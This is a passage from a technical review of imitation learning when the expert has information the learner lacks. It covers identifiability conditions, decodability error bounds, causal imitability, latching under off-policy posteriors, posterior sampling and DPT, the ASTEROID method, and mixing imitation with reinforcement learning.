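The copied policy does not need to seek the missing information if doing what the expert would do reveals it anyway. Choudhury and colleagues attribute their method's success to this condition. In one of their applications, a program plans a route for an autonomous helicopter by examining possible positions one after another. Each examination reveals nearby obstacles, so the program reduces its uncertainty as it plans and needs no extra steps to do so. In a simulated canyon, the trained program examined 18 positions, compared with 2,531 for A*, a standard search algorithm.

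The resulting behaviour can even look like deliberate search. In another test, a wall with a single gap blocked the way, and only the expert knew where the gap was. When the gap was equally likely to be anywhere along the wall, the learner went to the middle of the map and then searched along the wall. When 70% of the gaps were at the bottom and the rest at the top, it tried the bottom first. Each step was a reasonable move towards a possible gap and also showed whether the gap was there.

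In other tasks, the expert is rewarded for looking. Choudhury and colleagues trained a robot to map unknown objects, rewarding it for each new piece of surface its sensors covered. An expert with the full map still has to visit good viewpoints, so the learner gets plenty of examples of looking. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026) applies the same idea to prediction problems in which a system chooses which measurements to take. The teacher knows the correct answer, but its actions are choices of measurement, so a learner that copies it does gather information. Averaging still limits how well the learner can choose, because the teacher may select different measurements in cases that look identical to the learner.

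Information that arrives gradually can also be enough. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) study tasks in which a hidden fact stays fixed throughout an episode and the learner's observations eventually reveal it. They prove that a learner trained on its own behaviour can match the expert's average reward in the long run if it can recover from its early mistakes. Tiger Door meets neither condition, because the learner finds out nothing without the button and cannot undo a wrong choice. In the driving task, the child comes into view without any effort by the learner, but too late for a car travelling at the speed limit.

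## When can a better-informed expert be copied without loss?

A learner can copy a better-informed expert without loss if it can always tell from its own history what the expert would do. An expert might know the colour of every parked van, but if it drives past red and blue vans in the same way, a learner with a greyscale camera can copy it perfectly. Researchers have stated this condition in several ways, some of which allow a little error.

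### Exact agreement

Warrington and colleagues call an expert and a learner an *identifiable policy pair* if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,h)\sim \pi}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^E(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid h)\big)\big] = 0.$$

This average is zero only if the learner gives every action the same probability as the expert does in every situation the learner reaches. The learner then earns the same return as the expert. If the expert is optimal given full knowledge of the state, no learner could do better, so the learner is optimal too.

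The expert's MDP and the learner's POMDP form an *identifiable process pair* if every optimal expert agrees exactly with its own averaged copy. Warrington and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that, for such a pair, on-policy copying of any optimal expert converges to the best policy available to the learner, provided the updates are exact and the policy class is rich enough.

The identifiability requirement covers every optimal expert because some tasks have several. If two routes are equally good, an expert that always goes left is easy to copy, but another might choose based on something the learner cannot see. A learner copying the second expert would choose at random and do just as well, so identifiability is sufficient for copying to work but not necessary. Warrington and colleagues consider identifiability a strong assumption that is unlikely to hold in practice.

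Nearly satisfying identifiability does not limit how much reward the copy can lose, as the parked vans showed. If one episode in a thousand contains a hidden hazard that the expert steps around, the divergence at that spot is 0.0079 nats, regardless of the penalty for hitting the hazard. But the copy walks into almost every hazard, so it loses 0.1 points per episode on average if the penalty is 100 points, and about 1,000 if the penalty is a million.

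### Histories that reveal the state

Identifiability depends on how the optimal experts behave, so it is hard to check before solving the task. Cai and colleagues looked for a condition on the environment alone. One candidate was *γ-observability*, which requires that when two beliefs differ by some amount, the observation probabilities they imply differ by at least γ times that amount. They proved that copying can fail in such POMDPs even with unlimited data, although algorithms can find nearly optimal policies for them in quasi-polynomial time, which is only somewhat longer than polynomial.

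Their counterexample, shown here with γ = 0.5 and one choice of rewards, lasts a single step. The state is 1 with probability 1/3 and 2 with probability 2/3. State 1 always produces observation A, while state 2 produces A or B with equal probability. Action 1 earns 1 in state 1, action 2 earns 0.1 in state 2, and the other combinations earn nothing. The expert picks the right action for each state and earns 0.4 on average.

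After observation A, both states are equally likely, so the copy picks each action half the time and earns 0.275 on average. A learner that always picked action 1 would earn 0.5. Over all episodes, the best learner averages 0.367 and the copy 0.217, an avoidable loss of 0.15. The learner has no way to gather information in this task, so the loss comes entirely from averaging the expert's actions across states. Copying gives the expert's labels in the two states equal weight, although ten times as much reward depends on the label in state 1.

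Cai and colleagues then propose the *deterministic filter condition*. The first observation must determine the first state, and from then on there must be a function $\psi_t$ such that

$$s_t = \psi_t(s_{t-1},\, a_{t-1},\, o_t).$$

An agent that knows the previous state can thus work out the current one from its last action and its new observation. Cai and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to requiring the full history to determine the state. The learner's belief then always puts probability one on a single state, so the average over states has only one term and the copy is identical to the expert. This holds for any expert that acts on the state, so the condition is stricter than identifiability and rules out even uncertainty about the colour of a van.

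Several known classes of POMDP satisfy it. In one class, the agent knows its starting state and every action has a deterministic outcome, so it can track its state by remembering its actions, even if the observations are worthless. In a *Block MDP*, no two states can produce the same observation, so the latest observation identifies the state. In a *k-step decodable* POMDP, the last $k$ observations and actions identify the state. For example, one image of a moving robot does not show its velocity, but a few consecutive images may. Cai and colleagues also allow $k$ to be unknown and as large as the length of the episode.

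Their training method uses the condition directly. They run the expert in the simulator and record each state together with the previous state, the previous action and the new observation. The learner uses these records to build a decoder that computes the current state from the other three. In use, the learner replaces the true previous state with the decoder's previous output, and passes each new output to the expert's policy. The policy itself is unchanged, so the learner only has to learn the decoder.

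The expert's own episodes are enough for this training. Until the decoder makes its first mistake, the learner acts exactly as the expert would, so it reaches only states that the expert visits. If the decoder makes a mistake in a fraction $\epsilon$ of episodes, the learner loses at most $H\epsilon$, where $H$ is the number of steps and the reward per step is at most 1.

The number of episodes and the computing time grow polynomially with the size of the problem, the episode length and the accuracy required. Without privileged information, a $k$-step decodable task can need on the order of $A^k$ episodes, where $A$ is the number of actions. With four actions, this is about a million episodes for $k = 10$ and about a trillion for $k = 20$. Cai and colleagues also compared their method to three forms of reinforcement learning that use privileged critics, on eight sets of tiny POMDPs that satisfied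 the condition. Copying had the highest average reward in all eight sets, though often by less than the variation between runs.

### Histories that almost reveal the state

Song and colleagues tested whether the history determines the state in three simulated tasks with moving figures. They trained networks to predict the state from recent images and found errors that persisted, especially in the first few steps. Weaknesses in the networks could account for some of this, but the researchers concluded that perfect decoding is probably too much to expect. They therefore measure how far a task falls short of it. The *decodability error* of a policy $\pi$ at step $t$ is

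$$\varepsilon_t(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,1 - \max_s b_t(s)\,\big].$$

If the learner's likeliest state always has a probability of 0.95, the error is 0.05. For a total reward between 0 and 1, Song and colleagues prove that the averaged copy $\bar\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\pi^E) - J(\bar\pi) \;\le\; 2\sum_t \varepsilon_t(\bar\pi).$$

The factor of two arises because the copy acts on a state drawn at random from its belief, and the true state has the same distribution. Two independent draws differ with probability $1 - \sum_s b(s)^2$, which is at most $2(1 - \max_s b(s))$. Summing this bound over the steps gives an upper limit on the chance that the copy ever departs from the expert, and one departure can lose at most the whole reward.

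For a trip past a single parked van with a 5% chance of a pedestrian behind it, the bound is 0.10. The copy and the expert actually act differently with probability 0.095. In half of these cases the copy fails to brake for a pedestrian, and in the other half it brakes when no pedestrian is there. If a collision loses the whole reward and needless braking loses none of it, the loss is 0.0475.

The bound loosens as tasks get longer. An error of 0.01 at each step gives a bound of 0.2 over ten steps but 2 over 100 steps, which is uninformative because the total reward cannot exceed 1. This limit on reward also explains why the bound is consistent with the hidden hazard that carries a million-point penalty. When such a task is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, its ordinary gains and losses become tiny, so a small loss on that scale can be enormous in the original points.

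The error has to be measured on the histories the copy itself produces. In Tiger Door, pressing the button reveals the goal's location. The copy doesn't press it, so its error stays at 0.5 until it reaches one of the two possible locations. Song and colleagues note that some assumption of this kind is necessary to exclude tasks that require active information-gathering.

### Why random dynamics matter

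To find out when the error stays small, Song and colleagues analysed a *perturbed Block MDP*. Each observation identifies the state with probability at least $1-\delta$, and otherwise can be anything, even one that points to the wrong state. For example, a sensor might report whether a hidden light is red or green and be wrong 5% of the time. The expert sees the light and presses the matching button.

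If the light never changes, the learner's evidence accumulates. One reading gives odds of 19 to 1, and three readings that agree give odds of 6,859 to 1. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for every perturbed Block MDP with deterministic dynamics and sufficiently small $\delta$. The decodability error falls exponentially with each step, and its sum over all steps is of order $\delta$ however long the episode lasts.

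If the light instead changes at random before every step, old readings don't help and the error remains 0.05. The expert always presses the right button, and a learner that follows its sensor does so 95% of the time. The averaged copy's random choice matches the light with probability $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$. Song and colleagues construct a task of this kind in which no learner's behaviour can stay close to the expert's, however long its memory. The distance between the two behaviours grows in proportion to $\delta$ times the number of steps until it approaches its maximum.

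This distance measures differences in behaviour, not reward. With the changing light, a copy will almost certainly depart from the expert at some point in 100 steps. But if each correct press earns the same amount, the copy's avoidable loss is only 4.5% of the expert's reward. It loses another 5% because it cannot see the light.

Reinforcement learning depends on a different property, *belief contraction*. This concerns the difference between the belief based on the full history and the belief based on only the last $L$ steps. For a perturbed Block MDP with $S$ states, Song and colleagues prove that the expected difference, summed over states, is at most

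$$2\min\{1,\ \sqrt{S}\,(8\delta)^{L/2}\}.$$

With 100 states and $\delta = 0.02$, the bound is 0.51 for a memory of four steps and 0.013 for eight. It holds for both random and deterministic dynamics. When the light changes at every step, the latest reading contains all the available information, so a short memory loses nothing, but the learner is still uncertain about the light. Reinforcement learning can find the best response to that uncertainty, whereas a copy averages the actions of an expert who has no such uncertainty.

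A longer memory therefore keeps improving the guarantee for reinforcement learning, but the guarantee for copying can stop improving once the remaining uncertainty comes from the dynamics. Computing time grows exponentially with the length of the memory.

### Copying against reinforcement learning with motor noise

Song and colleagues then compared the two approaches in simulations of a running two-legged walker, a walking dog and a walking humanoid. One approach used behaviour cloning or DAgger to copy the experts from the last three images. The other learned directly from the images, using the same reinforcement learning algorithm that had trained the experts. They repeated each experiment five times.

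Without added randomness, DAgger performed best on all three tasks. It also converged faster than reinforcement learning, even counting the time spent training the expert. Behaviour cloning did about as well on the walker, but worse on the dog and the humanoid.

For the dog and the humanoid, the researchers then added random noise to every motor command, with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, and gave the learners two, three or four images. Reinforcement learning generally improved relative to DAgger as the noise increased, and outperformed it at the higher noise levels. More images sometimes helped reinforcement learning, though training took longer, but they did not help DAgger.

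These results fit the theory but do not confirm the mechanism. The noise was artificial, and adding it hardly changed Song and colleagues' estimate of belief contraction. The estimate also failed to predict which tasks suited reinforcement learning. It was worst for the dog task, where reinforcement learning came closest to the optimum.

In another experiment relevant to the dispute over compounding errors, Song and colleagues varied the episode length from 50 to 450 steps. Behaviour cloning lost markedly more reward per step in longer episodes, while DAgger was less affected. Foster and colleagues had found that length had little effect in similar tasks where the learner could represent the expert's policy. Song and colleagues conclude that missing information may be a more basic cause of compounding errors than a shortage of demonstrations.

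### Hidden facts that do not affect the reward

A learner can sometimes match an expert's reward even when it cannot predict the expert's actions. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) study this using causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. They call an expert's performance *imitable* if the recorded data determine a policy for the learner that yields the same distribution of rewards as the expert's policy in every model consistent with the graph.

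Their main example uses drone recordings of traffic. They contain the cars' speeds and positions, $Z$, and the driver's acceleration, $X$, but omit the tail light of the car in front, $L$, which the driver could see. In the first graph, the tail light influences both the driver's acceleration and the reward, $Y$, and the driver's performance isn't imitable. In a simple model with this graph, the driver always earns 1, while a learner that copies the driver's accelerations from $Z$ earns 0.5.

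The second graph is the same except that it has no arrow from the tail light to the reward. The driver still reacts to the light, but only out of habit. A learner that copies the driver's average behaviour at each speed and distance chooses each acceleration as often as the driver did in the same circumstances. Since the tail light affects the reward only through the driver's acceleration, the learner earns as much as the driver. The pair still fails Warrington and colleagues' test, because the learner's actions differ from the driver's.

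In general, the learner can safely copy the distribution $P(x \mid z)$ if it can observe a set of variables $Z$ such that, once the arrows leaving the action $X$ are deleted from the graph, $X$ and the reward are independent given $Z$. Any remaining dependence means that the expert's action reflects a hidden cause of the reward. Zhang and colleagues prove that performance is imitable in their sense if and only if such a set exists. When none exists, a learner may still succeed in a particular case, because the recorded data can rule out some of the models that the graph allows.

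The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) gives a simpler rule, drawn from robotics: privileged information is safe if the learner can reconstruct it from what it perceives when deployed. A driving example in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) fits this rule. A human driver reacts to car horns, but the learner has no microphone. In the paper's model, the positions of the surrounding cars determine whether a horn sounds, so a learner with cameras on all sides can match the driver's reward of 1. Without the side cameras, no learner can get more than 0.5. The rule is stricter than it needs to be, though, because a learner that copies the habitual reaction to the tail light loses nothing even though it cannot reconstruct the information.

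Tasks with several decisions need a more careful check. Kumor and colleagues describe a task with two hidden coins and two actions, in which the expert's first action always matches the first coin. The learner can then observe whether the coins agree. In recordings of the expert, this observation and the first action together reveal the second coin, on which the reward depends. When the learner acts for itself, it chooses the first action without knowing the first coin, so the action reveals nothing and the learner earns 0.5, compared with the expert's 1. A standard criterion for sequences of decisions does not detect this problem because it allows the learner to treat its earlier actions as if the expert had chosen them.

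To apply Kumor and colleagues' own criterion, one starts with the last decision, replaces the expert's policy there with the learner's, and works backwards. A task can meet the criterion even if the learner cannot copy an early action properly, as long as later actions cancel the effect of the mistake.

### Testing an expert before copying it

In most practical tasks, engineers have neither a complete causal graph nor an exact belief. They can still measure how well the learner's history predicts the expert's action. Song and colleagues define the *action-prediction error* as

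$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,1 - \max_a \bar\pi(a \mid h)\,\big],$$

and show that it can replace the decodability error in their bound. It ignores any uncertainty that makes no difference to what the expert does, such as the colour of a van. The expert therefore matters as well as the task, and Song and colleagues found that experts trained with extra motor noise can be easier to predict.

This test should use histories generated by the learner and labelled by the expert, because the expert's own past actions can reveal what it knows. A high error might also result from a weak network or too little training. One way to check is to give the same network the hidden state as an extra input. If the error disappears, the missing information was responsible. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* reports a similar investigation for a teacher that chooses which measurements to take.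 It measured how much of the teacher's ranking a learner could recover from visible inputs, and ruled out the network's architecture and poor generalisation, among other explanations, for what the learner could not recover. Even so, on a set of medical data the learner achieved 90% of the attainable gain in accuracy for less than a quarter of the cost of taking every measurement.

Prediction errors matter only in so far as they cost reward. A standard identity gives the cost exactly:

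$$J(\pi^E) - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(V^E(s_t) - Q^E(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

Here $V^E(s)$ is the expert's expected return from state $s$, and $Q^E(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and the expert then takes over. The difference between them is zero when the agent takes either of two equally good routes, and large when it drives on towards a pedestrian it cannot see.

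The imitation gap is the total loss, so it includes losses that no learner could avoid. In Zhang and colleagues' model of the first tail-light graph, the gap is 0.5, and all of it is unavoidable because the speeds and positions contain no information about the light. *PAST* (2026) gives an example in which all of the loss is avoidable. A learner writes a string of bits and succeeds only if they are all the same. At first it writes random bits, so with ten bits it succeeds on average once in 512 attempts. The teacher knows the last bit of the learner's attempt and repeats that bit from the start, which always succeeds. But the learner's earlier bits don't predict the last one, so the teacher's advice averages to an even split between 0 and 1. The learner already chooses bits that way, so training changes nothing. It could have succeeded every time without the teacher's information by writing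 any first bit and repeating it.

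## Can memory and practice make up for what the learner cannot see?

A learner with a memory can sometimes work out what the expert already knew. *Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration* (2026) gives the example of a robot that lifts an object and detects that its weight is off-centre. If the robot remembers this after putting the object down, it can choose a better grasp next time. But adding a history of observations to a policy trained by imitation often makes it perform worse, according to *BPP* (2026). One reason is that a learner trained on the expert's demonstrations treats its own past actions as if the expert had chosen them.

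### Two ways to read a history

Swamy and colleagues analyse this mistake in *contextual MDPs*. These have a hidden context $c$, such as the weight of an object, which varies between episodes but stays fixed within each one. The expert knows the context and follows a policy $\pi^E(a \mid s,c)$. The learner has to form a belief about the context from its history, and there are two formulas it might use:

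$$p_{\text{off}}(c \mid h_t) \propto p(c)\prod_{i=1}^{t-1} \pi^E(a_i \mid s_i,c)\;T(s_{i+1} \mid s_i,a_i,c),$$

$$p_{\text{on}}(c \mid h_t) \propto p(c)\prod_{i=1}^{t-1} T(s_{i+1} \mid s_i,a_i,c).$$

The two beliefs differ only in the factor $\pi^E$, which belongs in the formula if the expert chose the past actions. If the learner chose them without knowing $c$, only their consequences are evidence about $c$. Behaviour cloning trains on recordings of the expert, so it produces the first belief, the off-policy posterior. Training on the learner's own episodes produces the second, the on-policy posterior.

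*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls the mistake *self-delusion* and illustrates it with two closed boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box, so a model fitted to recordings of the expert predicts a prize in whichever box is opened. If the model has to choose a box itself, it can only pick at random, but it still predicts a prize with certainty. The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as *interventions*, a term from causal inference for events that are set from outside and so provide no evidence about their usual causes.

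### Five arms and three failures

When the learner chooses repeatedly, the mistake also changes its behavior. Ortega and colleagues show this with a *bandit*, a task in which the agent repeatedly pulls one of several arms, each with its own chance of a reward. Theirs has five arms, one that pays out with probability 0.75 and four that pay out with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best but pulls it only with probability 0.6, and pulls each of the others with probability 0.1.

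Suppose the learner starts by pulling arm 3 three times and gets nothing. The table shows the learner's belief that arm 3 is the best and the probability that it will pull arm 3 next, under each posterior.

| Failed pulls of arm 3 | On-policy belief | On-policy chance of pulling it again | Off-policy belief | Off-policy chance of pulling it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
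| 1 | 0.077 | 0.138 | 0.333 | 0.267 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.500 | 0.350 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.105 | 0.667 | 0.433 |

A failure is three times as likely if arm 3 is not the best, so it should divide by three the odds that arm 3, rather than any other given arm, is the best. But the off-policy learner also multiplies these odds by six, because the expert pulls the best arm six times as often as any other. The odds therefore double with every failure, making the learner more confident in arm 3. Swamy and colleagues call the resulting repetition *latching*.

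Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs of 20 pulls for each kind of learner. Two of the three off-policy learners settled on a wrong arm, and one pulled it 19 times out of 20 and collected only five rewards. All three on-policy learners were mostly pulling the best arm by the end.

Swamy and colleagues ran a similar bandit for 2,000 steps, varying how often the expert erred and how often the feedback was wrong. The on-policy learner matched the expert wherever the problem was *identifiable*, meaning that the feedback carried some information about the best arm. It failed only when the feedback was wrong exactly half the time, when no method could succeed. The off-policy learner matched the expert in some settings and failed in others, with sharp boundaries between them. Where it failed, it could repeat its random first choice indefinitely, which gave a success rate of 1/5, no better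 than chance.

The boundaries are sharp because the outcome depends on which of two kinds of evidence is stronger. When an off-policy learner is almost certain of a wrong arm, its own pulls raise its confidence and the feedback lowers it. With the careless expert above, the two effects balance when the feedback is wrong about 14% of the time. Below that error rate the learner eventually abandons the arm, and above it the wrong belief can sustain itself. With an expert that is right only 40% of the time, the balance point rises to about 27%, because the expert's choices are weaker evidence. Similarly, Swamy and colleagues found that cloning tolerated a wider range of feedback errors when the expert was noisier.

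Engineers noticed latching long before this analysis. *MOON* (2026), a study of robots that follow spoken or written directions, describes an example from driving research in which a policy that receives its own speed learns that a stopped car tends to stay stopped. Hidden information is only one cause. When *MOON* replaced the robot's visual history with noise or with copies of the current frame, most of the harm from the history remained, so misread evidence cannot explain all of that harm. *BPP* attributes the problem to thin coverage, because a few demonstrations contain only a small share of the possible histories and a policy can latch onto accidental patterns in them. To address this, it gives the policy a few key frames instead of the whole history.

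### Learning from the learner's own attempts

The learner must practise to learn the on-policy posterior. Ortega and colleagues propose *counterfactual teaching*, which closely resembles DAgger but has a different purpose. If the learner can see everything the expert sees, DAgger's advantage over cloning shrinks as the learner's predictions improve. Otherwise, it still needs practice, however much data it has and however large its network is.

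Recordings cannot replace this practice. If the expert pulled arm 2 where the learner would pull arm 3, the recording doesn't include the result of pulling arm 3. Another recording might include it, but may come from an episode with a different best arm. Ortega and colleagues conclude that learning to adapt from demonstrations alone requires assumptions about the hidden variable.

Swamy and colleagues then ask how well practice can work. They call a task *asymptotically realizable* if a long enough history lets the learner act as the expert would, even though it can't at first. Let $\epsilon_{\text{on}}$ be the learner's eventual error on its own histories, and $\epsilon_{\text{off}}(t)$ its error at step $t$ on the expert's. The average imitation gap per step, in the limit of long episodes, is then at most

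$$H\,\epsilon_{\text{on}} \quad \text{for on-policy learners,} \qquad \sum_t \epsilon_{\text{off}}(t) \quad \text{for off-policy learners.}$$

The constant $H$ bounds how much harm a single mistake can do, like $u$ in DAgger's guarantee. In the bandit, a bad pull has no lasting effect, so $H$ is small. The on-policy bound depends only on errors that persist, whereas early errors permanently increase the off-policy bound.

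Early errors can matter a great deal. Suppose a learner on a cliff path steps off the edge at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$. Its error rate falls towards zero, but its chance of still being on the path after 99 steps is only 1%. On-policy training offers no protection here either, because the fall is permanent and $H$ grows with the length of the episode. A long-run average also hides losses during the search, so a learner can match the expert on that average after doing very badly at first.

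Swamy and colleagues also tested two simulated running robots. A two-legged robot called HalfCheetah had to run at a target speed that only the expert knew, and the learner observed only whether the robot was above or below that speed. The target for a four-legged robot called Ant stayed hidden from the learner for the first 200 steps. Behaviour cloning performed worse when the researchers gave it the last five time steps instead of the current one. DAgger showed no such sharp decline, and with the longer history it eventually predicted the expert's actions more accurately. The researchers ran each method only four times. They trained on 25 demonstrations, so limited coverage may have contributed to the behaviour cloning result.

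### Posterior sampling

Song and colleagues observed that an on-policy copy acts as if it had drawn a hypothesis from its belief. This is a form of *posterior sampling*, known in bandit problems as Thompson sampling. The agent draws a hypothesis, does what the expert would do if it were true, updates the belief with the result and repeats. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) had already described how to produce this behavior by training a network to predict expert actions. The agent explores because it keeps trying hypotheses that might be true and drops those the evidence rules out.

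*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It trains a *Decision-Pretrained Transformer*, or DPT, on many sampled tasks. For each task, the network receives a set of interactions and a state, and learns to predict the best action in that state. In use, DPT starts with no interactions and adds its own as it acts, while its weights stay fixed.

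Lee and colleagues prove that DPT is equivalent to posterior sampling if the network fits its training data perfectly and the interactions are *compliant*. Interactions are compliant if whoever collected them chose each action from the observed history alone, without privileged knowledge of the task. The same condition separates the two posteriors above. On new five-armed bandits, DPT performed as well as standard exploration algorithms, although nobody had trained it to explore. In Dark Room, a ten-by-ten grid with a hidden goal, it received random interactions with an average total reward of 1.1 and then earned 61.5.

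A second version of DPT was trained on interactions that included the expert's own actions, which violates compliance. It did better than the original when the interactions it received at test time also came partly from an expert. A learner is therefore right to treat actions as evidence when an informed expert took them, and this causes latching only when the learner treats its own actions the same way.

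### ASTEROID

DPT's theory assumes that the training interactions cover every history the learner might meet, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. A robot arm moving at random over a table will rarely touch the object it is looking for, so most random histories contain nothing useful. Poddar, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration*, therefore let the learner generate the histories. Their method, ASTEROID, starts with a learner that has copied the expert's recordings and then repeats three steps, here for round $k$:

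1. The current learner makes $k$ attempts at a task without knowing the hidden fact.
2. The expert, which does know it, performs the same task from start to finish.
3. The learner trains to predict each of the expert's actions, given the record of its own attempts and what the expert has observed so far.

Poddar and colleagues illustrate this with three doors, one of which is correct. At first, the learner picks a door at random on every attempt. In the next round, some of its histories contain a failure at door A. The expert's trajectories for these histories lead to door B or C, so the learner learns not to go back to A. After another round, it also learns that failures at A and B leave only C. It has learned to search by elimination, even though the expert never searched. Its chance of success is now 1/3 on the first attempt, 1/2 after one failure and 1 after two. It needs two attempts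 on average, compared with three if it forgot its failures.

Poddar and colleagues also found that ordinary DAgger, with a label for each step, can do worse than plain cloning. Suppose the doors are several steps away. For the same walk by the learner, the expert's labels point to A in some episodes and to B or C in others. A learner trained on these labels chooses a door afresh at every step and keeps changing direction, like the copy in Lighthouse. A cloned learner also guesses, but it continues towards the door it first chose. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives an extreme case. An agent starts in the middle of a chain, ten steps from each end, with a reward at only one end and ten steps per attempt. If it draws a new hypothesis at each step about which end has the reward, it gets there about once in 1,024 attempts, whereas keeping one hypothesis for the whole attempt gets it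 there by the second attempt at the latest.

This is compatible with Swamy and colleagues' result. In their bandit, every pull produces feedback, so the learner loses nothing by changing its guess at each step. Committing to a guess matters when testing it takes several consistent actions.

ASTEROID gets this commitment from the same inference that causes latching. During training, the expert takes the earlier steps of the current attempt, so the learner learns to treat those steps as signs of where the goal is. When the learner later acts alone, it reads its own steps the same way and keeps heading for the same door. The record of previous attempts contains only the learner's own actions, so the learner gives full weight to the failures in it.

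For tasks where the hidden state changes and there is only one attempt, ASTEROID lets the learner act until a random point, then hands control to the expert. The learner trains on the expert's actions from that point on.

### How well ASTEROID works

The theory bounds how far two learners can drift from posterior sampling over $K$ episodes. A learner trained on a fixed set of histories, with an error of at most $\epsilon$ on that set, can have an error of up to $k\epsilon$ in episode $k$, because mistakes compound as they do in behaviour cloning. Its total error is therefore at most of order $\epsilon K^2$, which falls to order $\epsilon K$ if the learner trains on its own histories. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 20 episodes, the bounds are 2.1 and 0.2. These are upper bounds, so they don't show that a learner with fixed histories must do that badly. They also measure the distance from posterior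 sampling, which may itself be worse than the best policy.

Poddar and colleagues tested ASTEROID in eleven environments, including grids, mazes, a simulated house and robot arms. They report about twice the return of the alternatives for the same amount of exploration, and up to 100 times fewer training interactions than reinforcement learning. They report the expert's training separately, which for the robot tasks took about eight hours of reinforcement learning. In a small five-by-five version of Dark Room, reinforcement learning was competitive, so the advantage depends on how difficult the search is. ASTEROID also relies on the hidden facts being similar to those in training. In a navigation task where the training goals were at a distance of 0.7 from the start, its normalised return was 0.99 for goals at that distance but 0.41 for goals at a distance of 1.0.

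In one simulated task, an arm had to pick up a cube using only its sense of touch and a record of its last actions. ASTEROID succeeded about 92% of the time, compared with about 48% for behaviour cloning. In another task, an arm with a camera on its wrist had to find a peg and insert it into a hole. ASTEROID succeeded about 78% of the time, while reinforcement learning from the same camera reached 10% after about four days of training.

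The researchers also had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 control the arm by writing short programs, which succeeded about 50% of the time. They conclude that frontier models still lack the ability to explore in this way, but their figures are weak evidence for this because most of the difference between Claude and ASTEROID existed before any information was hidden. With full information, Claude succeeded about 65% of the time and the expert about 90%. Hiding the information lowered Claude's success rate by about 15 percentage points, while ASTEROID finished about 12 points below its expert.

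Poddar and colleagues tested their method on a physical robot arm with the cameras switched off. They placed a cube somewhere in a strip of table 10 cm long and 2 cm wide, and the robot could sense only the positions of its joints and gripper. If the gripper closed completely, the cube wasn't there, and the robot trained with their method tried somewhere else. The cloned policy did not recover from a failed grasp. They report a 40% increase in success over cloning, but ran only ten trials of each method.

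### Searching without the button

In all these tasks, the learner finds out what it needs by doing something that the expert would do in some version of the task. It grasps where the cube might be or walks to a door that might be correct. Posterior sampling is limited to such actions, because its action probabilities are still an average of the expert's. It therefore never presses the button in Tiger Door, which the expert never presses. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that their learner cannot reduce its uncertainty if the missing information lies outside the expert's range of behaviour.

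*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* isolates the problem in a bandit with $k$ ordinary arms, where arm $\theta$ gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. An extra action gives a reward of $1/(2\theta)$, so using it once reveals $\theta$. Posterior sampling never chooses this action because its reward is never the highest, and instead tries the ordinary arms one at a time. With 100 arms, it fails 49.5 times on average before it finds the right one, whereas using the extra action first would sacrifice less than one point of reward.

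The harm depends on whether the learner gets another episode with the same goal. If the goal in Tiger Door stayed in place for ten episodes, a posterior sampler would average −54 in the first and earn 6 in each of the other nine, for a total of 0. A learner that pressed the button once, in the first episode, would total 56. If the goal moved after every episode, the sampler would average 56 points less per episode than a learner that pressed the button each time, and remembering earlier episodes would not help.

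A learner can overcome this limit if it values information directly. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, propose choosing actions to minimise the ratio

$$\frac{(\text{expected loss compared with the best action})^2}{\text{information gained about which action is best}}.$$

This rule can choose an action with a poor reward if the action reveals enough. *Optimistic Information Directed Sampling* (2024) explains that, for a close variant of the revealing action, the method takes that action once and plays the winning arm from then on.

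Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, tested a learned version of posterior sampling in a grid with four coloured buses. The buses' destinations changed from one problem to the next, and a map in the grid showed where each one went. The agent had one episode to explore and a second to reach a goal quickly. An informed expert takes the right bus without needing the map, so posterior sampling spends the first episode riding one bus and never reads the map. Liu and colleagues calculated that posterior sampling remains suboptimal here even with a perfect expert and the exact belief.

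Their own method, DREAM, did learn to read the map. During training, it has access to a label that identifies each problem. It learns by reinforcement which facts about the problem help it reach the goal, such as the bus destinations, and discards the rest. A separate exploration policy is then rewarded for each step that makes those facts easier to predict from what the agent has observed. DREAM uses privileged information to learn which facts to look for, without needing an expert to demonstrate how to find them.

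## When should a learner follow its expert, and when the reward?

DREAM learns to read the map because its training depends on reward, not on agreement with an expert. In principle, any learner that receives a reward can discover actions its expert never takes, but trial and error alone can take too long, as in Tiger Door. Engineers therefore often combine imitation with reinforcement learning, and must decide how much weight to give each.

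### Imitation first, reinforcement learning afterwards

A learner usually copies the expert until it is reasonably competent and then improves by reinforcement learning. Weihs and colleagues note that this has worked remarkably well in many applications, including Go, robot control and navigation.

Imitation followed by reinforcement learning fails on Poisoned Doors. After the imitation stage, the learner rarely tries door 1, the one with the combination lock. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only actions that the learner takes, so the learner has to stop opening the other doors before it can search for the code. In experiments by Weihs and colleagues, three versions of this recipe earned −0.17, −0.45 and −0.50, while reinforcement learning from scratch earned 0.

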